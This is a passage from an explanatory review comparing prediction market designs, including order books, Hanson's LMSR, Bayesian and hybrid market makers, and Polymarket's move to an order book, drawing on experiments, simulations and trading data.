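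The experimenters compared an order book and the LMSR with two other designs. In a pari-mutuel market, the system used at racetracks, people buy tickets on outcomes and the winners share the pool. In an iterated poll, players state their probabilities five times, seeing the group's average between rounds. Everyone then receives the same payment, based on the logarithmic score of the final average.

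The last two columns show how often each design beat the forecast a player could calculate from the rules without seeing any flips.

| Design | Error, two outcomes | Error, eight outcomes | Beat the no-flips forecast, two outcomes | Beat the no-flips forecast, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 | 38% | 0% |
| LMSR | 0.419 | 0.527 | 36% | 25% |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 39% | 4% |
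| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 41% | 31% |

The LMSR was clearly more accurate than the order book with eight outcomes. It was less accurate with two, though that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The poll did well in both games, and the journal version of the study, *Prediction Markets* (2010), concludes that the poll beats the order book when information is complex.

The order book had too few trades for eight contracts. Trading fell from 5 transactions a minute in the easier game to 2.6 in the harder one, where 46% of transactions were in the two most active contracts. Players even mispriced contracts whose value they could have calculated. The chance of three tails was 32% and the chance of three heads was about 5%, whatever flips players saw, yet the order book's prices for these two results were less accurate than any other design's.

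The poll had two advantages. Everyone received the same payment, so nobody gained by misleading the others. Healy and colleagues counted 14 players in the order book, 5 in the LMSR and 3 in the poll who first moved the forecast away from the pooled answer and later toward it. Averaging also reduces the effect of one confused player's answer, whereas the last trader sets an LMSR's final forecast.

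The LMSR's opening price may partly explain its poor result in the easier game. It started at 50%, although the rules implied a 30% chance of heads. If the pooled answer is 27%, the first player to move the forecast from 50% to 30% collects about 98% of the available reward without using any private information. Only about 2% is left to reward players for combining what the three of them saw.

The last two columns of the table give reason for caution about all four designs. In most periods, the group would have done better to ignore its flips. In the easier game, someone who always answered 30% would never have had an error above 0.14, about half the order book's average. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well each design limited the effect of its players' mistakes.

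The samples were also small. The 32 periods per design in each game came from four groups totaling 12 people, and no group used both the order book and the LMSR. The LMSR and the poll also paid players a subsidy, which averaged 26 cents per player per period in the easier game and 35 cents in the harder one, while the order book paid none.

In *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009) tested ways of forecasting linked events. One setting had three people and three yes-or-no variables, and the other had six people and eight variables, which have 256 combinations. Each person had different information, and only some of the variables were related. They compared separate markets for each variable with two markets that covered the combinations, a call market and an automated market maker. They also asked each person for probabilities and combined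 the answers in two ways.

Hanson wrote in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2008) that laboratory experiments had confirmed that combinatorial markets are feasible and accurate. He invented the market maker and helped to run the experiments, so he was not a neutral judge. The experimental markets also had six people, far fewer than most real markets have.

### Simulated traders

In *Comparing Prediction Market Mechanisms* (2018), Klingert and Meyer of Hamburg University of Technology simulated thousands of markets under each design with identical traders. They copied the set-up of a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter. Twelve traders each start with 200 units of money and two contracts. A contract will be worth 0, 40 or 100, with equal chances, and each trader knows one value that it will not have. If the true value is 40, half the traders know that it isn't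 0 and half know that it isn't 100, so their combined information is enough to work out the value.

The standard simulated trader averages the two values still possible, then buys at random prices below that average and sells at random prices above it. A trader who has ruled out 0, for example, will buy below 70. The market closes after 60 steps. In the LMSR version, traders start with money but no contracts. Klingert and Meyer set *b* at 17.31 so that the market maker's largest possible loss was comparable to the value of the starting contracts traders receive in the order-book version.

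The researchers varied the number of traders, the money, the contracts, the length of the market, the trading strategies and the true value. They ran each of the 1,215 resulting combinations 100 times per design. They measured error as the squared difference between the price and the true value.

| Measure | Order book | LMSR |
|---|---|---|
| Trades per market, standard setting | 10.7 | 35.0 |
| Standard deviation of the final price, standard setting | 13.8 | 2.2 |
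| Error, true value 40 | 224 | 110 |
| Error, true value 40, a third of traders acting at random | 640 | 114 |
| Error, true value 0 | 1,322 | 1,793 |
| Error, true value 100 | 1,692 | 1,850 |
| Error, average of all settings | 1,327 | 1,361 |

The LMSR had more trades in 1,108 of the 1,215 settings and steadier prices in 1,131. But it was more accurate in only 585, and the order book was more accurate in the other 630, so neither design was better overall. The LMSR's advantage was clearest when some traders acted at random, because one foolish trade can move an order book's price a long way but moves an LMSR's price by only a point or two with this *b*.

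The true value affected accuracy far more than the design did. These traders don't learn from the price, so the price tends toward the average of their fixed estimates. When the value is 40, half of them think the contract is worth 70 and half think 20, for an average of 45. When the value is 100, the estimates are 70 and 50, so the average is 60 and the squared error is 1,600. When it is 0, the average is 35 and the squared error is 1,225. The order book's errors are close to these figures. The LMSR's errors are larger at both extremes, which would happen if its price had started near 50 and not finished moving.

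Klingert and Meyer also attribute the LMSR's trouble at the extremes to traders running short of cash after paying the market maker. Raising each trader's starting money from 200 to 300 units cut the LMSR's error from 1,793 to 1,618 when the value was 0 and from 1,850 to 1,738 when it was 100. But the standard trader would not pay more than 70, regardless of cash.

Real people can do better than this. Someone who has ruled out 0 and notices that nobody is offering to sell below 50 could work out that the others haven't ruled out 100, and that the contract must therefore be worth 100.

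To check that their simulated traders were realistic, Klingert and Meyer compared them with the 48 people in the 2006 experiment. They checked whether each rule would have allowed each person's actions. For example, if someone's information made a contract worth 30 on average, selling it at 20 broke the standard rule. A person acting at random would obey any of the rules about half the time. The standard rule best described 31 or 32 of the 48 people, while 14 were not clearly different from random traders. Klingert and Meyer then tried rules that also used recent prices, and a rule mixing a person's own estimate with the last price fitted about as many people as the standard rule did. The overall error was similar, at 1,185 for the people and 1,079 for the standard simulated traders.

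The simulation was checked against the behavior of 48 people, which is more checking than most market simulations get, but all of them traded on an order book. The LMSR results assume that people would follow the same rules when trading against a formula that sets prices. The 48 people were also a poor model of a market that works well, since *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists the 2006 experiment among laboratory markets with substantial mispricing. Traders with more time or practice might therefore learn from prices in a way that the simulated ones can't.

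In his Harvard undergraduate thesis, *The Relative Accuracy of LMSR and CDA Prediction Markets*, Beasley (2020) used data on what traders in a set of order-book markets believed to simulate LMSR markets on the same events. On average, the two designs were about equally accurate across a variety of LMSR settings. Which design did better in a particular market depended heavily on that market's liquidity, so he combined the two forecasts using weights based on liquidity. The combined forecast was more accurate in many cases.

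Beasley's method keeps the events and the beliefs the same, which no laboratory study of different groups can do. But the traders formed those beliefs while using an order book. In a real LMSR market, they would have seen different prices and might have revised their beliefs differently.

### The same contracts on two exchanges

Between 2010 and 2013, the exchanges Intrade and iPredict listed many of the same contracts, mostly on American elections. Intrade used an order book, while iPredict used a market scoring rule. Karimi (2017), in *Essays in Corporate Prediction Markets*, matched 129 contracts and compared up to a month of prices at five-minute intervals. He tested whether past prices on one exchange helped predict prices on the other, much as Gruca and Rietz did for the IEM and Kalshi.

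| Result | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Each exchange helped to predict the other | 75 |
| Only Intrade helped to predict iPredict | 18 |
| Only iPredict helped to predict Intrade | 4 |
| Neither | 26 |

These counts cover the 123 contracts for which the thesis lists a result. Where each exchange helped to predict the other, Karimi concludes that they absorbed information at the same speed. In 80% of those cases iPredict had fewer trades, which he takes as evidence that a market scoring rule needs less trading to absorb information as quickly. In the market on whether Mitt Romney would win the 2012 South Carolina primary, for example, Intrade had 4,670 trades and iPredict 1,742.

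But iPredict's traders could see Intrade's prices. If one of them moved iPredict's price to match, a single trade could reproduce a price that had taken dozens of trades to reach on Intrade. iPredict's lower trade count would then reflect copying, which takes few trades under any market design. The thesis's introduction also says that a subsidised market aggregates information faster when there are fewer than 310 trades, but the chapter itself calls the evidence for such a threshold inconclusive. iPredict led on only four contracts, which is too few to establish one.

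Karimi did not test accuracy, but he lists each contract's average price over the period he studied, which allows a rough comparison. In the last month of the 2012 presidential race, a Republican victory averaged 28.2 cents on iPredict and 36.8 cents on Intrade, and Barack Obama won. In 11 of the 15 states with matched contracts, the winner's average price was higher on iPredict. The Democrats won all 11, and Intrade was closer in all three states that the Republicans won. The state results therefore reflect a single disagreement about the national race, which iPredict's traders happened to judge better. In the market on who would succeed Pope Benedict XVI, Intrade did better on two of the leading candidates, Archbishop Angelo Scola and Cardinal Marc Ouellet, neither of whom became pope. Scola averaged 23 cents on Intrade and 33 cents on iPredict.

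Company markets raise the same difficulty. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets inside Google and Ford, which used different trading designs but also had different employees and asked different questions. Any of these differences could explain a gap in accuracy.

Hewlett-Packard's internal market shows that an order book can need extra traders to keep it active. According to Klingert and Meyer, 20 to 30 people forecast figures such as next month's sales, and the market beat the official forecast in six of eight cases. The company had five people from its research laboratory take part to keep trading going, a job an automated market maker would have done. Ken Kittlitz of Consensus Point, which sold prediction market software, reported that markets with Hanson's formula had at least ten times as many trades as those without it. The simulation found about three times as many in its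 standard setting.

### A market maker that learns from trades

Other researchers have tested automated market makers against each other. The LMSR's *b* is fixed, so its price keeps moving up and down if traders keep disagreeing. In *A Bayesian Market Maker* (2012), Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues designed an alternative whose price settles as evidence accumulates.

Their program describes the contract's value with a bell curve, defined by its mean and standard deviation. It assumes that each trader's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Following the Glosten and Milgrom reasoning from the previous section, it sets the ask equal to the contract's average value given that the trader's estimate is above the ask, and it sets the bid in the same way for sellers.

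Suppose the contract pays up to 100, the program's mean is 50, and its standard deviation and the traders' errors are both 5. The bid is then 45.7 and the ask 54.3. If a trader buys, her estimate must be above 54.3, so the program raises its mean to 54.3 and lowers its standard deviation to 4.0. The next bid and ask are 51.7 and 57.0. Even if she instead asks for a price to buy and then declines, the program raises its mean to 51.0, because her estimate is probably between 50 and 54.3.

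As the standard deviation shrinks, the spread narrows and each trade moves the price less. If the true value then changes, the price barely responds. The program therefore checks whether its last five or ten trades would have been more likely if its standard deviation were twice as large, as a long run of purchases with no sales would be. If so, it doubles the standard deviation, and the price can move quickly again.

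The disadvantage is that the operator's loss has no limit. An LMSR's price always approaches $1 as traders buy more, but the Bayesian program's price depends on the value it infers from recent trades. If it keeps selling at around 50 and the contracts turn out to be worth 100, it loses about 50 on each one, and the formula doesn't limit how many it sells.

Brahma and colleagues tested the program against the LMSR with 9 to 17 people at a time. Everyone traded in two markets at once, one run by each market maker. The markets were based on a ball moving at random on a screen. One contract was worth the chance that the ball would reach the right edge before the left, and the other was worth the chance that it would reach the bottom before the top. The two chances were equal in each experiment, and players estimated them by watching the ball. In two experiments, the chance changed partway through.

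Error in the table is the typical gap between the price and the true value, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Traders | Bayesian profit | LMSR profit | Bayesian error | LMSR error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Steady value | 11 | 47,232 | −1,350 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 2. Changing value, everyone sees the same ball | 9 | 8,973 | −1,511 | 16.0 | 20.7 |
| 3. Steady value, two minutes of watching | 17 | 4,084 | −1,602 | 2.2 | 14.4 |
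| 4. Steady value | 17 | −10,589 | −2,619 | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| 5. Steady value | 17 | 9,135 | −3,169 | 1.5 | 11.2 |
| 6. Changing value, separate balls | 17 | 20,226 | −92 | 6.5 | 8.9 |

The Bayesian program made more money in five of the six experiments and was more accurate in four. The same people traded in both markets, which is a strength of the experiments because one reckless player can spoil a comparison between groups. In the first experiment, a single player willing to buy at 100 supplied about 30,000 of the program's profit. The experimenters then gave players smaller starting sums, banned them from selling contracts they did not hold, and had the program check its last ten trades instead of five. These changes may have helped the program in the later experiments.

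In the fourth experiment, the true value was 19, far below the opening price of 50, so players had to sell to move the price to the right level. They were slow to do so, and the program lost four times as much as the LMSR. In simulations with artificial traders, the program's worst loss was larger still, at 689,536, while the LMSR could not lose more than 10,397. The program still made an average profit of 25,223 with that same mix of traders, but an operator who ran only one market could not rely on that average.

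The liquidity-sensitive rule of Othman and colleagues, which makes the market deeper as trading grows, had a different weakness in these tests. It adjusted slowly when the value changed after a lot of trading.

In 2013, Christian Slamka, Bernd Skiera and Martin Spann also used simulation to compare market makers, including the one used by the Hollywood Stock Exchange. According to Klingert and Meyer, they found the LMSR more accurate than the others but less robust. Klingert and Meyer's own simulation included an order book, which the 2013 study did not. The order book's prices were even less steady than the LMSR's, so Klingert and Meyer see the LMSR as a compromise between the order book and the other market makers.

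### Why the results conflict

The laboratory and simulation studies all found that an LMSR produces more trades per contract than an order book. Their results on accuracy differ when there is only one question to answer. Healy and colleagues found that the order book was more accurate, Klingert and Meyer found that the more accurate design depended on the true value, and Beasley found no difference on average.

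The LMSR's opening price, which has no counterpart in an order book, may explain part of the conflict. In the Hamburg simulation, the LMSR did best when the true value was in the middle of the range and worst when it was at either end. In the coin game, it opened at 50%, although the sensible starting point was 30%. An LMSR that opened at a reasonable forecast might have done better in both studies, but neither varied the opening price.

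Subsidies are another confounding factor. In the coin games, the LMSR paid players to take part and the order book didn't, so the LMSR's advantage with eight outcomes could come from the payments, the formula or both. An operator can subsidise an order book too, as Hewlett-Packard in effect did with its five extra traders. The researchers' choice of *b* can also affect how well the LMSR does.

The studies also measured accuracy differently. Healy and colleagues used the best forecast that could be calculated from everyone's information as their benchmark, while the Hamburg simulation used the contract's actual value. A market can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because even the best forecast of a coin flip is often far from the result.

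A better test could use Brahma and colleagues' layout, with an order book replacing one of the market makers. The same people would trade under both designs at once, with equal subsidies, and the experimenters could vary *b* and the opening price. The two markets would need different true values, or players could copy the price from one to the other, as iPredict's traders could with Intrade.

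## Why do the largest prediction markets now use order books?

Polymarket opened in 2020 with an automated market maker that used the constant-product formula, and switched to an order book in late 2022. Its main rival, Kalshi, also runs an order book. The CFTC approved Kalshi as an exchange in November 2020. The earliest Kalshi trade in the data for Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prices on both exchanges, is from July 2021.

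Both now handle far more money than the IEM. The 2024 figures for Kalshi and Polymarket below come from Feil and Nendel.

| Market | Period | Value of trading |
|---|---|---|
| IEM, both markets on the 2024 presidential vote | 499 days to 29 September 2024 | $23,060 |
| Kalshi, winner of the 2024 presidential election | Whole market | more than $500 million |
| Polymarket, winner of the 2024 presidential election | Whole market | about $3.7 billion |
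| Kalshi, 2026 midterms | To election day | more than $1.4 billion |
| Polymarket, all markets | July 2026 | about $12.9 billion |

Sports accounted for more than four fifths of Polymarket's trading in July 2026. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) counts $28.4 billion of trading in about 623,000 Polymarket markets, an average of roughly $45,600 each. A few huge markets pull that average up, so the typical market is smaller. Kalshi allows positions of up to $7 million in a contract, according to Bergring's bachelor's thesis at Aalto University, *Mechanisms, Efficiency and Probabilistic Accuracy of Scalable Prediction Markets* (2025). The IEM's limit is $500.

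### What the formula cost the people who funded it

The operator of an LMSR accepts a limited loss in exchange for a forecast. Polymarket's first design passed that loss to the users who funded its markets. Anyone could add money to a market's pool, which traded according to a formula, and the providers shared a fee on each trade, typically 2%.

Suppose a provider buys 100 bundles for $100 and puts them in an empty pool, so the price opens at 50 cents. Traders then correctly raise the price to 90 cents. They pay in $200 and leave the pool with 33.3 "yes" contracts and 300 "no" contracts. At 90 cents and 10 cents each, these are worth $60, so the provider has lost $40 and earned $4 in fees. Fees would cover the loss only if traders exchanged about $2,000 of contracts, and most of those trades would have to cancel each other out.

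In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets*, Singh (2025) reconstructed the deposits and withdrawals in 2,643 of these pools. Of 2,041 providers, 26% made money, 59% lost money and the rest roughly broke even. Among those who earned at least $10 in fees, 37% made money. Busier markets brought in more fees, but the average loss exceeded the average fee income at every level of trading. The provider who earned the most in fees, about $131,000, lost about $489,000 on the contracts.

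Some liquidity providers protected themselves by depositing money very briefly or withdrawing it before the event was settled. This makes the pool shallow as the outcome becomes clear, when prices need the most correction.

Singh found that supplying quotes was much more profitable on the order book. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the order book, because its order book figures include only accounts that bought and sold repeatedly and were active in at least five markets. Singh also valued those accounts' leftover contracts at the last trade price instead of what the contracts eventually paid.

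The losses fit the explanation that Zang and colleagues give for the move to order books: a formula has to accept every trade, whereas a price maker posts only offers she expects to profit from. Feil and Nendel emphasise price makers' freedom to revise their quotes. Bergring argues that in busy markets an order book offers cheap trading without the subsidy a formula needs. These are researchers' explanations, not Polymarket's account of its decision. A company that lists hundreds of thousands of markets can't easily fund a formula in each one, and users stop funding formulas once they notice that they usually lose.

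### Why the blockchain mattered

Polymarket's contracts are recorded on a blockchain, a shared public record on which each change costs a small fee and takes time. If the whole order book were kept there, a trader would pay and wait each time she posted, changed or cancelled an offer. An automated market maker sets prices by formula and needs only one entry per trade, so it suited early blockchain markets better.

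Polymarket got around this by taking the order book off the blockchain, a design it calls "hybrid-decentralized". A trader signs an order that states a price, quantity and expiry time, and sends it to the company. The company's computers match it with other orders, and a program on the Polygon blockchain, where a transaction costs a fraction of a cent, then exchanges the money and contracts. Price makers can therefore change their quotes for free. In return, traders have to trust the company not to delay their orders or favor someone else's, just as IEM and Kalshi traders have to trust their operators. Polymarket ran the first version of this system until April 2026, according to *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026).

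The matching step also saves traders from having to split bundles themselves. If one person bids 60 cents for "yes" and another bids 40 cents for "no", the program takes their combined dollar, creates a bundle and gives each the contract they wanted. On the IEM, somebody would first have to buy the bundle and then sell its contracts. Polymarket also shows a bid for "yes" at 60 cents as an ask for "no" at 40 cents, so the two contracts share one set of offers.

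Markets with many outcomes are harder, since each outcome still has its own book. Polymarket added a converter that turns "no" contracts into "yes" contracts and cash, but not the reverse. Suppose there are three candidates, and a trader buys "no" on A for 60 cents and "no" on B for 70. If C wins, both contracts pay $1, and otherwise exactly one does. The pair is worth $1 plus a "yes" contract on C, so the converter exchanges it for those. If somebody is bidding 33 cents for "yes" on C, the trader turns $1.30 into $1.33 at once. But if she buys "yes" on all three for a total of 97 cents, she has to hold the contracts until the event is settled to collect her $1, whereas the IEM would buy back the set immediately.

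Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found that mispricing was much rarer in the direction the converter covers. They estimate that traders made $1.12 million from mispricing, all but $32,000 of it through the converter. Prices on many-outcome markets still don't add up to exactly $1, so a reader who wants probabilities has to normalise them. When Zang and colleagues compared markets at the same stage, the midpoints in ten-outcome markets added up to between 3 and 13 cents more than in two-outcome markets. The excess was largest 7 to 30 days before settlement.

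### Paying people to post offers

An order book spares the operator the losses of an automated market maker's formula, but Polymarket still pays traders to keep offers in the book. Its liquidity rewards give each market a daily pool of money, which traders share according to how useful their waiting offers are. According to Singh, an offer counts only if it is above a minimum size and within a set distance of the midpoint between bid and ask. Larger offers score more, as do traders who quote both sides, and the score rises with the square of an offer's closeness to the midpoint. If closeness is measured as the distance left to the limit, and the limit is 3 cents, an offer 1 cent from the midpoint scores four times as much as an equally large offer 2 cents away.

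The payments let price makers offer better prices. In the earlier example of adverse selection, a price maker thinks an event has an 80% chance and knows that a quarter of traders already know the outcome, so she has to ask 87 cents to break even. At 85 cents she loses about 2 cents on each contract she sells. If rewards pay her 2 cents a contract, she can ask 85 cents, and some of the reward money ends up with the informed traders who buy from her.

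So the rewards subsidize information, as the LMSR does, and the operator's cost is also limited in advance. But Polymarket pays for offers near the current midpoint, whether or not that midpoint is a good forecast, whereas the LMSR pays whoever moves the price toward the truth. Polymarket's kind of reward makes it cheaper for informed traders to act, but someone still has to have a better forecast than the market's and trade on it.

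Polymarket also pays rebates to price makers and price takers alongside its liquidity rewards, according to its change log for late 2026. New fees help to pay for these. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that Polymarket introduced them on cryptocurrency markets in January 2026, on sports in February and on other subjects in March. Feil and Nendel report that in July 2026 Polymarket was also paying 3.25% a year on eligible positions in some long-dated markets, including the one on the 2028 presidential election. This reduces the cost of tying up money for two years to correct a small pricing error. Kalshi's price makers are usually professional firms, according to Bergring.

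### Where price makers' profits come from

Zang and colleagues studied 2026 data on 738,393 trades over about a day in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which pay according to whether the price of Bitcoin rises or falls. The regular price makers earned 91.4% of their profit when the contracts settled, and less than 9% from trading beforehand, such as buying at 49 cents and selling at 51. The contracts they held at settlement paid off 56.8% of the time. After fees, the price makers finished $45,300 ahead, while ordinary traders lost $66,700.

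Other studies suggest that this is not limited to Bitcoin. Zang and colleagues cite Pat Akey and co-authors, who studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Profitable accounts tended to post limit orders and end up on the winning side, while losing accounts tended to accept these offers with market orders. On Kalshi, Robert Bartlett and Maureen O'Hara found in 41.6 million trades that price makers accumulate the unpopular side of a contract and hold it until settlement. Traders who overpay for the popular side in effect cover the price makers' losses to better-informed traders.

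The pattern resembles the one in Iowa's 1988 market, where the few traders who posted offers near the price earned more than everyone else. The reason is open to dispute, and it matters for forecasting. If price makers profit because they know more than their customers, their offers add information to the price, but if they profit only because their customers overpay, the price may reflect little of their knowledge.

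### Do informed traders avoid the order book?

Zang and colleagues take the second view and argue that the order book is the wrong place to look for information. Two of the three authors work for Gensyn, a company that runs an LMSR market, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

Their model has an order book and an LMSR running side by side on one event. Suppose the price is 50 cents and everyone knows that coming news will move the right price to either 60 or 40. Price makers have to post their offers first and can't cancel them. A price maker who asks 55 cents will sell to informed traders if the news is good, and lose 5 cents a contract. She avoids losing to them only if she asks at least 60 cents and bids no more than 40, for example by asking 63 and bidding 37.

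Good news raises the value of a "yes" contract to 60 cents. Informed traders won't pay the order book's price of 63 cents, so they buy from the LMSR, pushing its price from 50% to 60%. With *b* at 100, the LMSR loses an average of $2.01 to them. Uninformed traders who are too optimistic or too pessimistic then arrive. Some will pay 63 cents for "yes", and the price maker expects to gain 3 cents on each contract if she holds her side until settlement. Others want "no", which is now worth 40 cents. The order book offers it at 63 cents, so the LMSR can sell it to them at any price between 40 and 63 cents. If they bought enough to push the LMSR's price for "no" up to 63 cents, they would overpay by $10.83, more than the LMSR lost to the informed traders.

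In this account, price discovery happens in the LMSR, and both markets depend on traders who misjudge the price. The two can coexist if enough people overpay to cover the price makers' costs and the LMSR isn't deep enough to take all their customers. The effect of a deeper LMSR on the order book depends on how traders choose between them. If they accept the order book's firm price whenever it is good enough for them, its spread stays the same. If they always go where the next contract is cheapest, the order book loses business. Competing price makers then have to widen their quotes to cover their costs, while a single price maker narrows hers. Once the LMSR is deep enough, nobody posts offers in the order book.

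None of the transaction data can be used to test this division of labor, because they include no automated market maker. The model also removes the main advantage of an order book because its price makers can't cancel when news arrives, which Zang and colleagues list as a limitation. Real price makers sharply reduce the quantities they offer as a five-minute Bitcoin market nears its end with the result still in doubt.

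Price makers may also profit at settlement because they know more than their customers. This doesn't require inside information, and Akey and co-authors think insider trading is unlikely to account for the biggest winners' returns. In a five-minute Bitcoin market, a price maker with a fast feed of Bitcoin prices and a good formula can estimate the chance of each outcome better than most people. She would then hold the winning side more often than not, as the price makers did, and her quotes would reflect the best information in the market.

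In their Bitcoin data, Zang and colleagues also found that a contract priced near 29 cents paid out about 7% of the time in markets where the price kept moving one way, and about 37% of the time where it kept changing direction. They interpret this as a bias that depends on conditions. If they sorted the markets by price movements after the trade, though, some of the difference is automatic, because the cheaper side seldom recovers in a market that keeps moving one way.

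### Putting a formula inside an order book

An exchange can also combine the two designs. In 2003 Hanson proposed that each incoming order trade with either the LMSR or the best waiting offer, whichever gives the better price. A buy order trades with the LMSR until its price reaches the lowest ask, takes that ask, and then returns to the LMSR. Manifold works in much the same way with its own formula. Suppose a basic constant-product pool holds 100 "yes" and 100 "no" contracts, and another user is offering 50 "yes" contracts at 60 cents. Alice spends $60 on "yes". The first $22.47 moves the pool's price from 50% to 60%, the next $30 buys the 50 contracts on offer, and the last $7.53 moves the price to 62.8%. She gets about 103 contracts. Without the waiting offer, she would have got 97.5 and pushed the price to 71.9%.

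In Hanson's scheme, the exchange has to give the formula special access to incoming orders, and other traders can't see its prices in the book. *Price Evolution in a Continuous Double Auction Prediction Market* (Chakraborty, Das and Peabody, 2015) describes a version that trades like any other participant. Each time the best bid or ask changes, the program calculates how many contracts an LMSR would sell before its price reached the best ask, and offers that quantity at the average price. It uses the best bid in the same way to post an order to buy.

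Suppose *b* is 100, the program's own price is 50%, and the best bid and ask are 40 and 60 cents. An LMSR would sell 40.55 contracts at an average of 55 cents while moving from 50% to 60%, so the program offers 40.55 contracts at 55 cents. It also bids 45 cents for the same number, and the spread falls from 20 cents to 10. Small trades cost a little more than they would with an ordinary LMSR. Ten contracts, for example, cost $5.50 instead of $5.12. The program's greatest possible loss is still $69.31.

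Chakraborty and colleagues simulated four designs: an order book alone, an LMSR alone, Hanson's combination and their own. In each simulation, 500 traders arrived one at a time. Each estimated a coin's chance of heads from 20, 40 or 100 flips, then posted a random price that would be profitable if the estimate were right. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times.

The LMSR alone came within 5 points of the true chance much sooner than the others, followed by the order book alone, the researchers' own combination and Hanson's. The order book alone also had the steadiest prices. Adding a formula to the order book made the forecast slower and less steady, which the researchers had not expected. But their program had narrower spreads than the order book alone, and in both combinations traders bought and sold at better prices, by the traders' own estimates, than in either pure design. The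 program also lost less money than the LMSR or Hanson's scheme.

The slow convergence may occur because the simulated traders never change their minds in response to the price. The delay shrank when each trader had seen more flips and their estimates were closer together. Still, if adding a formula to an order book narrows spreads, the forecast doesn't necessarily improve. Zang and colleagues note that hybrid designs exist but have not scaled, and the largest exchanges have chosen to pay price makers instead.

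### Did the change improve the forecasts?

There seems to be no published measure of Polymarket's accuracy before and after the switch. The nearest comparison, by Gebele and colleagues, tests whether related prices agree with each other, but prices that agree can still be wrong. Their sample from before the switch has 51 events and about 53,000 trades, while their main order-book sample has 32,702 events and 259 million trades. They warn that the two periods differ in trading volume, liquidity and much else, so the comparison can't show the effect of the design change. Le's Polymarket data begin in March 2023, after the switch. Rahman and colleagues list the connection between a market's design and its accuracy as an open question.

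Researchers could measure whether the switch to order books made prices more accurate, because the trades in the old pools are on a public blockchain. They could score the prices in Singh's 2,643 markets by squared error and compare them with later markets on similar subjects. However, Polymarket grew enormously in the same years, so better scores could come from more traders and more money rather than from the order book. Singh's data on the pools run until November 2024, two years after the order book arrived. If any of those pools covered the same events as order-book markets, comparing the two would be a cleaner test, though traders could have copied prices from one to the other.
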